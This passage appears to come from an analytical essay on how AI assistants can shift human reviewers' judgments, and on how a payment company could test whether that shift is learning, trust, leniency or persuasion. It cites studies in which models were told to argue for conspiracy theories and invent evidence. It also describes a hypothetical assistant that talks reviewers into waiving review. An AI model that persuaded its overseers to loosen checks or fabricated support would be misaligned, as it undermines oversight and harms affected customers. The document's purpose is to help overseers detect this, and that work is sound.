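Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among software developers. Fifty-two developers learned an unfamiliar Python library by completing short tasks, and half of the developers had an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without the assistant, that half averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked alone. Developers who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had let it write the code. Since they chose how to use it, this difference may only mean that more curious developers learn more.

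An exploratory trial in British schools had a more encouraging result. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi compared text-based tutoring by people with tutoring by an AI whose messages human tutors checked before sending. Students solved 66% of problems on the next topic after AI tutoring and 61% after human tutoring. The trial involved only 165 students, but it tested whether learning carried over to new problems from a later topic, which is the kind of spread that interests the payment company.

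Experts can learn from an AI too. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and selected several positions to illustrate each one. Four leading grandmasters first tried the positions alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions than they had at first. This is consistent with the story experiments, where seeing several examples of an idea helped. But with only four players and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from warming up, and the players may have matched AlphaZero's moves without fully understanding them.

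Even experienced professionals may get worse at working unaided. Rani and colleagues compare their result with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. At four Polish centres, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so the 6-point fall may be partly or entirely due to changes in patients or workload over the same period.

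For the payment company, a generalized change near zero can therefore have two parts that cancel. The reviewer may have learned about labels but also become less watchful because she expects the assistant to catch mistakes. Her accuracy on the rounding changes would help separate the two, since being less watchful can affect it but a lesson about labels can't. If that accuracy falls relative to reference overseers, the company should suspect that the lesson about resending was larger than it appears from her verdicts.

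### Giving the reviewer a hint

A reviewer who changes only the verdicts she discussed with the AI may have learned nothing she can apply to other cases, or she may have learned something she didn't think to use. The company can find out which by borrowing the method of the story experiments, which researchers have often used to study how people retrieve earlier problems from memory (Novick and Holyoak, 1991).

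The company first collects her verdicts on half of the related cases without giving her a hint. Before she judges the other half, it tells her, "Something you discussed with the assistant may help with some of these changes." The hint must not mention labels, time limits or particular changes, because a more specific hint could give away the answer. The students' hint was just as vague, and they still had to pick the right story out of three and work out how it applied.

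The reviewer must judge cases without the hint first, because it can't be taken back. She might then do better on the second half simply through practice. To rule out practice as the explanation, the company should give the hint to a random half of the exposed reviewers and let the rest continue without it. It should also give the hint to the reviewers who discussed rounding, for whom it is just as believable but no help in judging resending changes. If they also approve more of those changes after reading it, the hint is working as encouragement to approve.

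The second half of the cases needs to include both safe and unsafe changes. With twenty related cases, the last ten would include seven changes that stop within a day and three that continue for three days. The company would first subtract any change among reviewers who received no hint. The table shows how it might then interpret the results for reviewers whose verdicts on related cases had not changed before the hint.

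| Approvals of safe changes after the hint | Approvals of unsafe changes after the hint | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall or stay low | They know the argument and its limit but had not thought to use them |
| Rise | Rise | They took away the argument without its limit, or the hint encouraged approval |
| No change | No change | They have nothing they can apply, or can't work out how to apply it |

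The last row is ambiguous because a reviewer who remembers the right case must still see how its parts correspond to the new case and adapt the old answer to fit. In the experiments with a single memorized story, about a quarter of the students never solved the tumour puzzle, even after the hint. To separate a failure to adapt from a lack of knowledge, the company can then give the reviewer a plainer hint that names the argument about labels and see whether she handles the time limit correctly.

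A rough calculation shows how much the test adds. In the previous section's example, the probability that a reviewer had merely given in to pressure rose from 50% to 56% when her change was purely local. In the single-story experiments, 12 of the 21 students who had not solved the puzzle before the hint solved it afterwards. Suppose, then, that 60% of reviewers who learned something but showed only local change would improve after a hint, and that 10% of those who had merely given in would appear to. If a reviewer improved, the probability that she had learned something would rise from 44% to 82%. If she did not, the probability that she had merely given in would rise from 56% to 74%. The 60% and 10% figures are guesses for payment reviewers. Ten cases are also too few to judge one person with confidence, so the company should rely on the result for the group.

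Doing well with the hint doesn't make her a better overseer at work, where nobody will tell her that an earlier discussion is relevant. But it does mean that the company can change the review form instead of teaching her the argument again. It can add a line to the form for every payment change, for how long the change keeps resending and how long the bank keeps its labels, and then check whether her verdicts on new changes improve.

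## When change spreads because the overseer trusts the AI more

In the earlier example, approvals of currency-rounding changes rose by 3 points among reviewers who had only discussed resending. Greater trust in the AI could produce such a rise. The AI explains the labels clearly, and the reviewer's opinion of it goes up. A few days later, she reads a rounding change and comes to a line she can't follow. Before the conversation she would have sent the change back, but now she assumes that an AI so knowledgeable about payments got this line right too, and she approves the change.

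The assistant and the system that wrote the code may be different programs, but she may think of both as "the AI". She may also be readier to accept verdicts she expects the assistant to favour. For example, if it called several of her rejections overcautious, she may approve a borderline change because she thinks the assistant would approve it.

Two other general changes, leniency and suspicion, are easy to confuse with trust. A reviewer who has become more lenient approves more of everything, including code her colleagues wrote. One who has become more suspicious, perhaps because the assistant showed her one hidden fault after another, approves less. She will reject more good changes along with more bad ones, and the bad ones she catches can make her suspicion look like skill.

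### From one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's opinion of an AI on one task carries over to unrelated tasks. The 240 participants used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The experimenters scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each of ten questions per task, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves, and then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

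People who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next about 3 points more confident, and those who expected more of the AI let it answer more often. The first result is a correlation, so it may partly reflect lasting differences between people. But there is some evidence of a causal effect. The tasks came in random order, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's confidence at the start of the next when the analysis left out their stated beliefs.

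These figures allow a rough estimate of trust's effect at the payment company. If the conversation raised the reviewer's confidence in the AI by 20 points, her confidence in its work on another topic would rise by about 6 points. In the experiment's model, that would raise a 50% chance of relying on the AI to about 52.5%. Trust could therefore plausibly explain a 3-point rise on rounding changes, but it could hardly explain the 21-point rise on the changes she discussed.

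Researchers call accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that as users' trust rose, over-reliance rose (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance fell (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations compare averages at each level of trust, so the relationship looks stronger than it would for individuals. Because low trust went with more rejection of correct advice, the company shouldn't simply try to keep trust down.

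### Trust in an AI that argues for conspiracy theories

Growing trust is more of a concern if people come to trust an AI more even when it doesn't deserve it, and a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues suggests that they do. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. The experimenters had instructed the AI to argue for or against the theory and, in three of the experiments, allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

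| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the experimenters told it to argue for a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

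Participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, ratings rose by 0.51 points after the AI had argued for the theory and by 0.37 after it had argued against it. The difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, though it appeared again in the second experiment. For the payment company, the rise in both groups matters more than the difference between them. In the first experiment, people came to trust AI more even after a conversation in which about a quarter of the checkable claims supporting the AI's side were false. No group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, so it is unclear how much of the rise any friendly conversation would have produced.

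Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial than those who heard the case against it did. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI arguing for the theory was affirming something participants already found partly credible, while the other AI was challenging it. An assistant that helps a reviewer approve what she was already inclined to approve may gain her trust in the same way.

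Participants believed other conspiracy theories more after the AI argued for one, and less after it argued against one. Trust in the AI rose in both groups, so greater trust alone can't explain the opposite effects. Participants may have become more or less willing to believe in secret plots generally. They may also have guessed what the AI would say about the other theories and adopted that view, which would be a form of trust. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants that the AI takes the opposite view on some of the theories they hadn't discussed.

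People who trusted AI more beforehand were easier to persuade in either direction. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with a 5.4-point larger gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory. One conversation might therefore increase trust and make the next more persuasive. But the first experiment's larger rise in trust was only about a third of a standard deviation, which would widen the gap by less than 2 points if the relationship is causal. The effect might matter more for a reviewer who talks to the assistant every day, although frequent AI users were harder to persuade than other people.

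### An accuracy rule and a correction

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When assigned to argue for a conspiracy theory, it failed to do so in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, its effect was 64% as large as that of the standard model without the instruction. Its arguments against conspiracy theories were as effective as before. The company could give its review assistant the same instruction at almost no cost.

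The rule isn't a complete safeguard, because an AI can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context. An assistant could truthfully tell the reviewer that the bank ignores repeated labels and that thousands of shops rely on this, without mentioning that the bank deletes labels after a day. The reviewer could check each claim separately and find nothing wrong.

After the AI had argued for a theory, the experimenters told participants that it might have misled them and had a second AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief also ended below its starting level in the second experiment. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and addressed only the theory under discussion. The experimenters had measured trust and belief in other theories before the correction,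 so the experiment does not show whether those changes went away too. If the payment company discovers that the assistant gave a reviewer false information, the company should recheck her approvals on other topics as well as the changes she discussed with the assistant.

### When suspicion reaches true claims

Teaching people to doubt false claims can also make them doubt true ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Some participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging news or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false statements and three true ones.

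In the United States, five of the six versions significantly lowered belief in the false statements, by between 0.14 and 0.37 points on a four-point scale. Four versions also lowered belief in the true statements, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points. The two kinds of fact-check still helped people tell true from false overall, because belief in the false statements fell much further. The other four versions did not significantly help people do this. Results in Poland were broadly similar, but no effect in Hong Kong was statistically significant. A week later, the effects in the United States had disappeared.

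Hoes and colleagues found that people became more suspicious of claims, but most of the posts did not change their trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. Asking the reviewer whether she trusts the AI could completely miss this kind of suspicion. The company would see it only if its test included changes that she ought to approve, some of them by human colleagues.

### Separating judgment from readiness to approve

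Signal detection theory, which psychologists often use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, measures separately how well someone tells good cases from bad ones and how readily they say yes. It assumes that each change gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is, and that she approves every change whose impression is above some cutoff. Good changes make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves, which the simplest version of the theory takes to be equally wide.

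*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of her cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means that she approves readily. If H is the share of good outputs she approves and F is the share of bad ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. Suppose that before the conversation she approves 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Her sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and her criterion is 0. Afterwards she approves 90% of good outputs and 35% of bad ones, which gives z values of 1.28 and −0.39. Her sensitivity is almost unchanged at 1.67, but her criterion has fallen to about −0.45, meaning she approves more readily. This is a *criterion shift*,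 a change in how readily someone says yes without a change in how well they tell good cases from bad. The table compares it with other changes she might have made.

| | Good outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Readier to approve | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| More suspicious | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | +0.45 |
| Better at judging | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
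| Worse at spotting faults | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same distinction for language models that oversee AI recommendations. A convincing display of careful steps might make errors harder to catch, which would lower sensitivity, or it might give the overseer more to doubt, which would move the criterion towards rejection. When comparing studies, it matters what each one counts as "yes", because this determines the sign of the criterion. A negative criterion means a greater tendency to reject in *Beyond Accuracy*, but a greater tendency to accept the AI's advice in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

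The share of correct verdicts can hide a criterion shift. If nine in ten outputs are good, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% before the conversation to 87.5% after it, although her judgment hasn't improved. If only half are good, the same shift lowers her accuracy to 77.5%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people had similar overall accuracy with different designs of AI support, but required less evidence when the design centred on recommendations.

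The company can calculate d′ and c only for cases where it knows the right answer. It may need to add faults to some changes so that reviewers see enough bad ones. Even then, one reviewer's results will be imprecise. With 25 good and 25 bad outputs on each pass, a shift of −0.45 in her criterion would have a standard error of about 0.29, and the standard error for a change in her sensitivity would be twice as large. The company should therefore estimate the shift for the whole exposed group and subtract the shift among reference overseers. It can do this with a probit regression, which predicts approvals on the z scale, while allowing for differences between people and cases as before.

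A shift in her criterion for resending changes may not come from greater trust, because a false belief that banks never delete labels would also cause one. The company should therefore calculate the shift for rounding changes separately. Greater trust or leniency should also shift her criterion for those changes, but the false belief should not.

### Changing the name on the code

The company can distinguish trust from leniency by varying who reviewers think wrote the code. It prepares a set of undiscussed code changes and, for each reviewer, randomly labels half as the AI's work and half as a colleague's. Suppose that, after subtracting the shift in the reference overseers' approvals, approvals rise by 6 points under the AI label and 1 point under the colleague label. Leniency can explain 1 point, and the other 5 appear only when reviewers think the AI wrote the code. Equal rises under both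 labels would suggest leniency, and equal falls would suggest suspicion.

Swapping labels gives reviewers false information, so the company should do it only in a test that can't affect live software, and explain it to them afterwards. The company can avoid false labels by instead hiding the author's name on a random half of the changes. If the rise disappears when the name is hidden, trust in the source is a good explanation. If the rise remains, leniency is more likely, unless reviewers recognized the AI's style. To check for that, the company can ask them to guess who wrote each change and see whether they do better than chance.

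Source labels may matter less during the conversation itself. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarizes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which AI conversations lowered belief in conspiracies and other inaccurate claims, whether participants thought the messages came from an AI or a person. This suggests that the arguments caused most of the change, but it doesn't show how participants would have judged something else from the same source later.

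### When the assistant contradicts its own principle

The most revealing cases are those where following the assistant leads to a different verdict than following its principle. To find them, the company can run the assistant on many undiscussed changes and look for cases where it contradicts its own argument about labels, by recommending that the reviewer approve three days of resending or reject an otherwise sound change that stops after twelve hours. The company then shows the reviewer these recommendations alongside the code.

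A reviewer who relies on the principle will reject the first kind and approve the second, while one who relies on the assistant will do the opposite. The test needs both kinds because a reviewer who has become generally lenient would approve the three-day changes as well. It should also include cases where the assistant applies its principle correctly, so that reviewers don't learn to distrust every recommendation.

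She may occasionally have a good reason to follow the assistant, since it might have noticed something in the code that she missed. The company should ask her to give her reason in one sentence. It can check a reason like "It only retries on weekdays, and the label is renewed each morning," whereas "The assistant was right about the others" only expresses her trust in the assistant.

### Measuring trust, and changing it without an argument

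It is better to ask reviewers, "Of the next 100 changes this system writes, how many would be safe to approve?" The company can compare the answer with the system's actual record, and ask the same question about code by human colleagues. Answers about trust in AI in general, which the conspiracy experiments asked about, are hard to compare with anything. The company should ask its question before and after the conversation, again skipping the "before" question for a random half of reviewers.

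Suppose approvals of rounding changes rose most among reviewers whose trust in the AI rose most. Trust may have caused this, but a good mood or a wish to finish quickly could have raised both. To test whether trust is the cause, the company can change trust alone by giving a random group of reviewers, who have no conversation with the AI, an accurate summary of its good record on an unrelated job, such as translating help pages. If they also approve more rounding changes, trust can produce drift without any argument about payments. Comparing their rise with the 3-point rise in the main study would indicate how much of that drift trust might explain.

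### When more trust is reasonable

One could object that the reviewer's trust may be a form of learning. Someone who finds that a colleague's work is usually right should expect the next piece to be right too, and need less evidence before approving it. On this view, a criterion shift with unchanged sensitivity may be a sensible response to learning that most of the AI's changes are good.

The objection is correct but incomplete. *Beyond AI advice* models a person who forms an answer and then sees the AI's. In this model, accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. If the person starts accepting 90% of correct advice instead of 80%, and 35% of incorrect advice instead of 20%, their final accuracy rises from 90.2% to 91.9%. If the person is right 80% of the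 time and the AI 60%, the same shift lowers it from 83.2% to 79.6%. The formula treats their errors as independent, so it overestimates the accuracy of a reviewer who has picked up the AI's blind spots.

Signal detection theory can also show how good a record would have to be. The best cutoff depends on how common good outputs are and on the costs of the two kinds of mistake:

best c = (1 / d′) × ln[(share bad × cost of approving a bad output) / (share good × cost of rejecting a good one)]

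If the consequences of each kind of error stay the same, moving c from 0 to −0.45 is justified when the odds that an output is good have risen by a factor of about 2.1. A reviewer who thought 80% of outputs were good (odds of 4 to 1) would now have to think that about 89% were (odds of about 8.5 to 1).

The usual way to work out how much evidence this takes is to treat her initial belief as a number of imagined earlier cases, as Biswas and colleagues do. If her 80% is worth 20 cases, with 16 good and 4 bad, she would need to see about 18 more changes in a row turn out well, which would make 34 good cases out of 38, or 89%. If one of the new changes failed, she would need about 28 in total. If her initial belief is worth 100 cases, she would need about 90 successes in a row.

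A conversation about labels supplies little evidence that the AI's work is sound. The ten changes they discussed count towards its record only if someone has independently confirmed that the AI handled them correctly. The reviewer's own approvals can't count as successes, or each approval would help to justify the next. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence, since double charges may be rare. The company should take a random sample of changes, including some that reviewers would normally approve with little scrutiny, and have engineers test them without the assistant.

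The record should also come from similar work by the same version of the system. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, an AI that was right 90% of the time about pictures was right only 30% of the time about grammar. They treat any carryover of trust between their three tasks as irrational, which seems too strict, because a system that is good at one job may well be better than average at another. But evidence has to show how much better, and explaining a payment rule is a different job from writing rounding code.

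Within each task, their participants saw the correct answer every time, but they updated their opinion of the AI only about half as much as the standard formula prescribes. People in the conspiracy experiments came to trust AI more without seeing any such record of its accuracy, even when it had been instructed to mislead them. Reviewers may therefore give too little weight to twenty verified successes and too much to one impressive conversation. Showing them the AI's verified record separately for each kind of work would help correct both errors.

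Even when a record justifies greater trust, the company has to decide whether it wants its reviewers to act on that trust. Suppose they judge 1,000 changes, of which 900 are good. After the shift in the example, they reject 90 good changes instead of 180, but approve 35 bad ones instead of 20. The shift is worthwhile only if approving a bad change costs the company less than six times as much as rejecting a good one. If double charges make bad approvals more expensive than that, the company should ask reviewers to keep their old standard, however good the AI's record is.

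## When coherent change is still not learning

A reviewer can pass every test so far and still have become worse at her job. This happens when she adopts a false principle, changes her verdicts exactly where it implies she should, and applies it equally to everyone's code.

### A false principle that passes the tests

Suppose the payment company adds an off switch to some software changes so that an engineer can disable them within a minute. Thirty of the sixty changes in a new pool have a switch. The reviewer decides whether each change needs a full review or only a quick look. The assistant discusses ten of the switchable changes with her and argues that reversible actions need no review. It says that review exists to prevent mistakes that are hard to undo, and that anyone can undo these in a minute.

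Mistakes that are easy to undo usually do less harm, which makes the argument plausible, but switching off a change only stops what the code would have done next. That is enough if the change altered the colour of a button, because the old colour comes back. If it charged four hundred customers twice, the charges remain, and some of those customers may have missed their rent. Suppose that, of the thirty changes that can be switched off, eighteen have effects that end at that point and twelve have effects that last.

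The invented results below show the change, in percentage points, in how often reviewers waived the full review.

| Cases | Exposed overseers | Reference overseers | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed | +44 | +1 | +43 |
| Related (has a switch) | +42 | +1 | +41 |
| Unrelated (no switch) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 2 points are exposure-specific, and verdicts on the unrelated cases did not change. In the earlier example about labels, only 8 of the 21 points spread to related cases, and 3 of those 8 appeared in unrelated cases too. If spread to related cases distinguishes understanding from persuasion, these reviewers seem to have understood the false principle much better than the others understood the true one.

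The probes give consistent results. Before the conversation, the reviewer puts the chance that the company could safely release change 52 on a Friday evening at 80% if the change needs no full review and 30% if it does. Her confidence that it needs no full review then rises from 30% to 80%. Her rating of the Friday release rises from 45% to 70%, exactly as her beliefs imply, so the propagation ratio is 1. She also treats her colleagues' code the same way as the AI's, so greater trust in the AI doesn't explain the shift in her beliefs.

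The fault appears only when the company separates the twenty related changes by what the switch can undo.

| Related changes | Right verdict | Full review waived before | Full review waived after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 whose effects end | Quick look | 50% | 80% |
| 8 whose effects last | Full review | 10% | 70% |

The share of correct verdicts falls from 66% to 60%. If the shift had been limited to the ten discussed changes, each reviewer would have waived the full review for about 2.4 more changes that needed one. Because the shift was coherent and spread to other changes, the figure is about 7.2, three times as large.

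Her verdicts are coherent if they fit one another and her other beliefs, but they are correct only if they also fit what happens to customers, which she can't establish by comparing her own beliefs. She understands the principle in the sense that she can explain it and work out what follows from it. But on Hills's account she doesn't understand why her new verdicts are right, because many of them are wrong. Conversely, a reviewer might repeat the true rule that labels protect customers only until the bank deletes them, but never check how long a change keeps resending.

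### Errors that outlast the AI

People can carry an AI's error over to new cases even if the AI never argues for anything. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. A simulated AI labelled the samples correctly, except that it always called those with 40% dark cells positive.

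In the second experiment, 199 people each judged 60 samples, and about half of the people saw the AI's labels. Everyone then judged 25 more samples without the labels. In the third, 197 people judged samples both with and without the labels, in one order or the other. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. It also includes a later experiment with 243 people, from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026).

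| Group | Errors in first part | Errors in second part |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI and then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, AI and then alone (third experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, alone and then AI (third experiment) | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, AI and then alone, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, AI and then alone, warned about AI errors | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

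Judging alone first did not protect people from the AI's influence once its labels appeared. The unaided part of the second experiment also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a kind the AI had never advised on. People who had worked with the AI made almost no errors on clearer samples, but they put an average of 2.9 of these five in the category its error favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone. The AI's influence therefore spread to similar cases but not to clearer ones, which is the pattern expected of someone who has grasped a principle.

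One false rule could produce both results. Participants may have moved the dividing line between healthy and diseased tissue from 50% dark cells to below 40%. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people who had relied on the AI needed time to start looking carefully again, but looking carefully can't settle how to classify an evenly divided sample. Habit may also explain the results, because in this version of the task the AI labelled 40 of the 60 samples positive when only 30 were, so people who followed it had got used to answering "positive".

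The 2026 experiment repeats the main finding, although it comes from the same two researchers. Its evidence that a warning helps is weaker than the table suggests. Unwarned participants did significantly worse without the AI than people who had never used it, and warned participants did not, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. A similar warning in the previous experiment reduced errors but didn't significantly reduce their spread to evenly divided samples. Over 80% of those who used the AI in the 2026 experiment said they had noticed errors, and warned and unwarned participants both estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

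These were students and online participants doing a simple task, and they judged alone minutes after the AI's labels disappeared. A payment reviewer can draw on more knowledge. But people who worked alone made hardly any errors on this task, whereas the reviewer needs an assistant to judge some changes well.

### Feedback between people and AI

An AI may have learned its error from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed fifty people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those answers labeled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

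Fifty new people then judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, 56.3% of their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, were "sad", and the figure reached 61.4% in the last block. People paired with human partners showed no significant shift, partly because those partners were less biased than the network. When the experimenters presented the network as a person, people still picked up its bias, but more slowly.

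The network exaggerated the human leaning because the human answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot found that it reproduced a 3-point tilt towards "sad" when they trained it on otherwise correct answers, but answered "sad" every time when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt. If something similar holds for much larger systems, a payment company that trains its coding system on reviewers' verdicts should worry most about the code changes that are hardest to judge, where verdicts are noisiest.

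In another experiment, truth and error spread to new cases about equally well. The 120 participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, again answering before they saw the AI's estimate. With an accurate AI, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With an AI that overestimated by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. On a standardized measure, the two AIs influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

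Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasts. The direction of such influence depends on the AI. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated recommendations moved people's choices towards or away from gender stereotypes, though people could see the advice as they chose. Contact between people and AI also does not always amplify errors. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarized in networks that mixed people with AI.

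### How an irrelevant cause can lead to a principle

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers, who are practised at applying principles consistently, on a well-known pair of cases. In both, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In "Switch", the bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In "Push", the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

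People usually judge Push to be wrong. If they see it first, they tend to judge Switch wrong too, because the cases look alike. If they see Switch first, they tend to approve of it but still reject Push. The doctrine of double effect can account for their two different verdicts, since it holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect.

At the end of the study, 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap grew to 70% versus 28% when the order of another pair of cases worked in the same direction (Schwitzgebel 2012, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*). Each step makes sense given the one before, but the process starts with the order of the questions, which is no reason to accept or reject a moral principle.

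A larger study did not replicate the effect on the principle. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Order still changed verdicts on the cases. Across both groups, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first. Philosophers were no less susceptible than the others, even if they claimed expertise on the problem. But 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new study included other cases and told half its participants to reflect, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones. Together, the studies suggest that order reliably affects verdicts on cases and may sometimes affect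 principles.

Vividness, like order, could distort verdicts. Sinhababu (2013) argues that people accept the doctrine of double effect because they picture intended harms more vividly than foreseen ones, and that vividness is an unreliable guide. If so, differences in vividness could produce consistent verdicts across hundreds of cases.

A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that looking for a principle that fits one's verdicts is a normal method in ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that someone might well reach a true principle this way, but he was concerned that the principle people ended up with depended on influences they would not endorse.

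The payment company can check for this by randomizing the order in which the assistant discusses the ten changes. Some reviewers start with the button colour, where a quick look is obviously enough, and others start with the double charge. If the first group accepts the principle about reversible actions more often than the second, some of them accepted it because of the order.

### Tests that bring in something new

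Since the reviewer's beliefs already fit together, the company needs information from outside them, most directly from cases with known answers. Engineers can test changes in a copy of the payment system with invented customers, then switch the changes off and record any effects that remain. They can also apply the new principle to last year's incidents and count how many of the harmful changes it would have let through.

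The cases need to be ones where a true and a false principle give different verdicts. Button colours don't help, because a quick look is enough under both principles. A broad set of cases can also hide the problem. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people who had used the AI still got about 94% of the samples with a right answer correct once it was off, compared with 98% for people who had never used it. That gap is easy to overlook, but the people who had used the AI erred more than three times as often on the kind of sample it got wrong.

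Someone other than the assistant should supply the counterexamples, because the assistant may mention only exceptions that its principle survives. An engineer could show the reviewer a change that can be switched off but that emails the wrong balance to forty thousand customers. She might still waive the full review, abandon the principle, or narrow it to changes whose effects stop when they are switched off. The last response is the best one here. The engineer should also show her something that only looks like a counterexample, such as a change that leaves a harmless line in a log. If she gives up the principle for that too, she may just be easy to persuade.

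An engineer who rejects the principle can also write the strongest argument against it. Asking the reviewer to think of one herself may achieve little. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants in their larger study to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, with a pause of at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but their order effects were no smaller. Giving people a good opposing argument is a different treatment and may work better.

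A skilled writer can also talk someone out of a true belief, so the company should have the same engineer write an equally forceful argument against a principle it has verified, such as the one about labels and their time limit. If reviewers abandon both principles equally often, the test is measuring the engineer's skill at persuasion.

Before any of this, the company should ask the reviewer when her principle about reversible actions would give the wrong answer. If she says it never would, she probably hasn't looked for exceptions. But she might name a real limit, such as "when the switch is broken", and still miss the main flaw. Her answer shows how well she understands the principle, and an engineer has to judge whether she has named the right limits. The company should then check whether she applies them to new cases, since she may state a limit and forget to use it.

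Finally, some reference overseers can read the assistant's reasons in writing, while others read nothing. If waivers rise by 41 points among reviewers who talked to the assistant but by only 10 among readers, something about the conversation caused most of the increase, and the company should be suspicious. If they rise by 40 points among readers, the written reasons are persuasive enough by themselves, but they could still be false, because plausible falsehoods persuade readers too.

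Readers are more useful as critics. The company can ask each of them, working alone, for the best objection to the principle. If each has a 15% chance of noticing that a switch can't return anyone's money, the chance that at least one of twenty notices is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. This assumes that each reader notices or misses the problem independently of the others, which is less likely if they all use the same assistant.

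### When moral cases have no agreed answers

Engineers can't look up the right verdict in some cases. Suppose a code change retries a failed payment every morning until the customer's account has enough money. Engineers can find out how many customers would run out of money for food, but not whether collecting the debt this way is fair. The assistant persuades the reviewer that a company may collect what it is owed as soon as it can, and she approves every related change.

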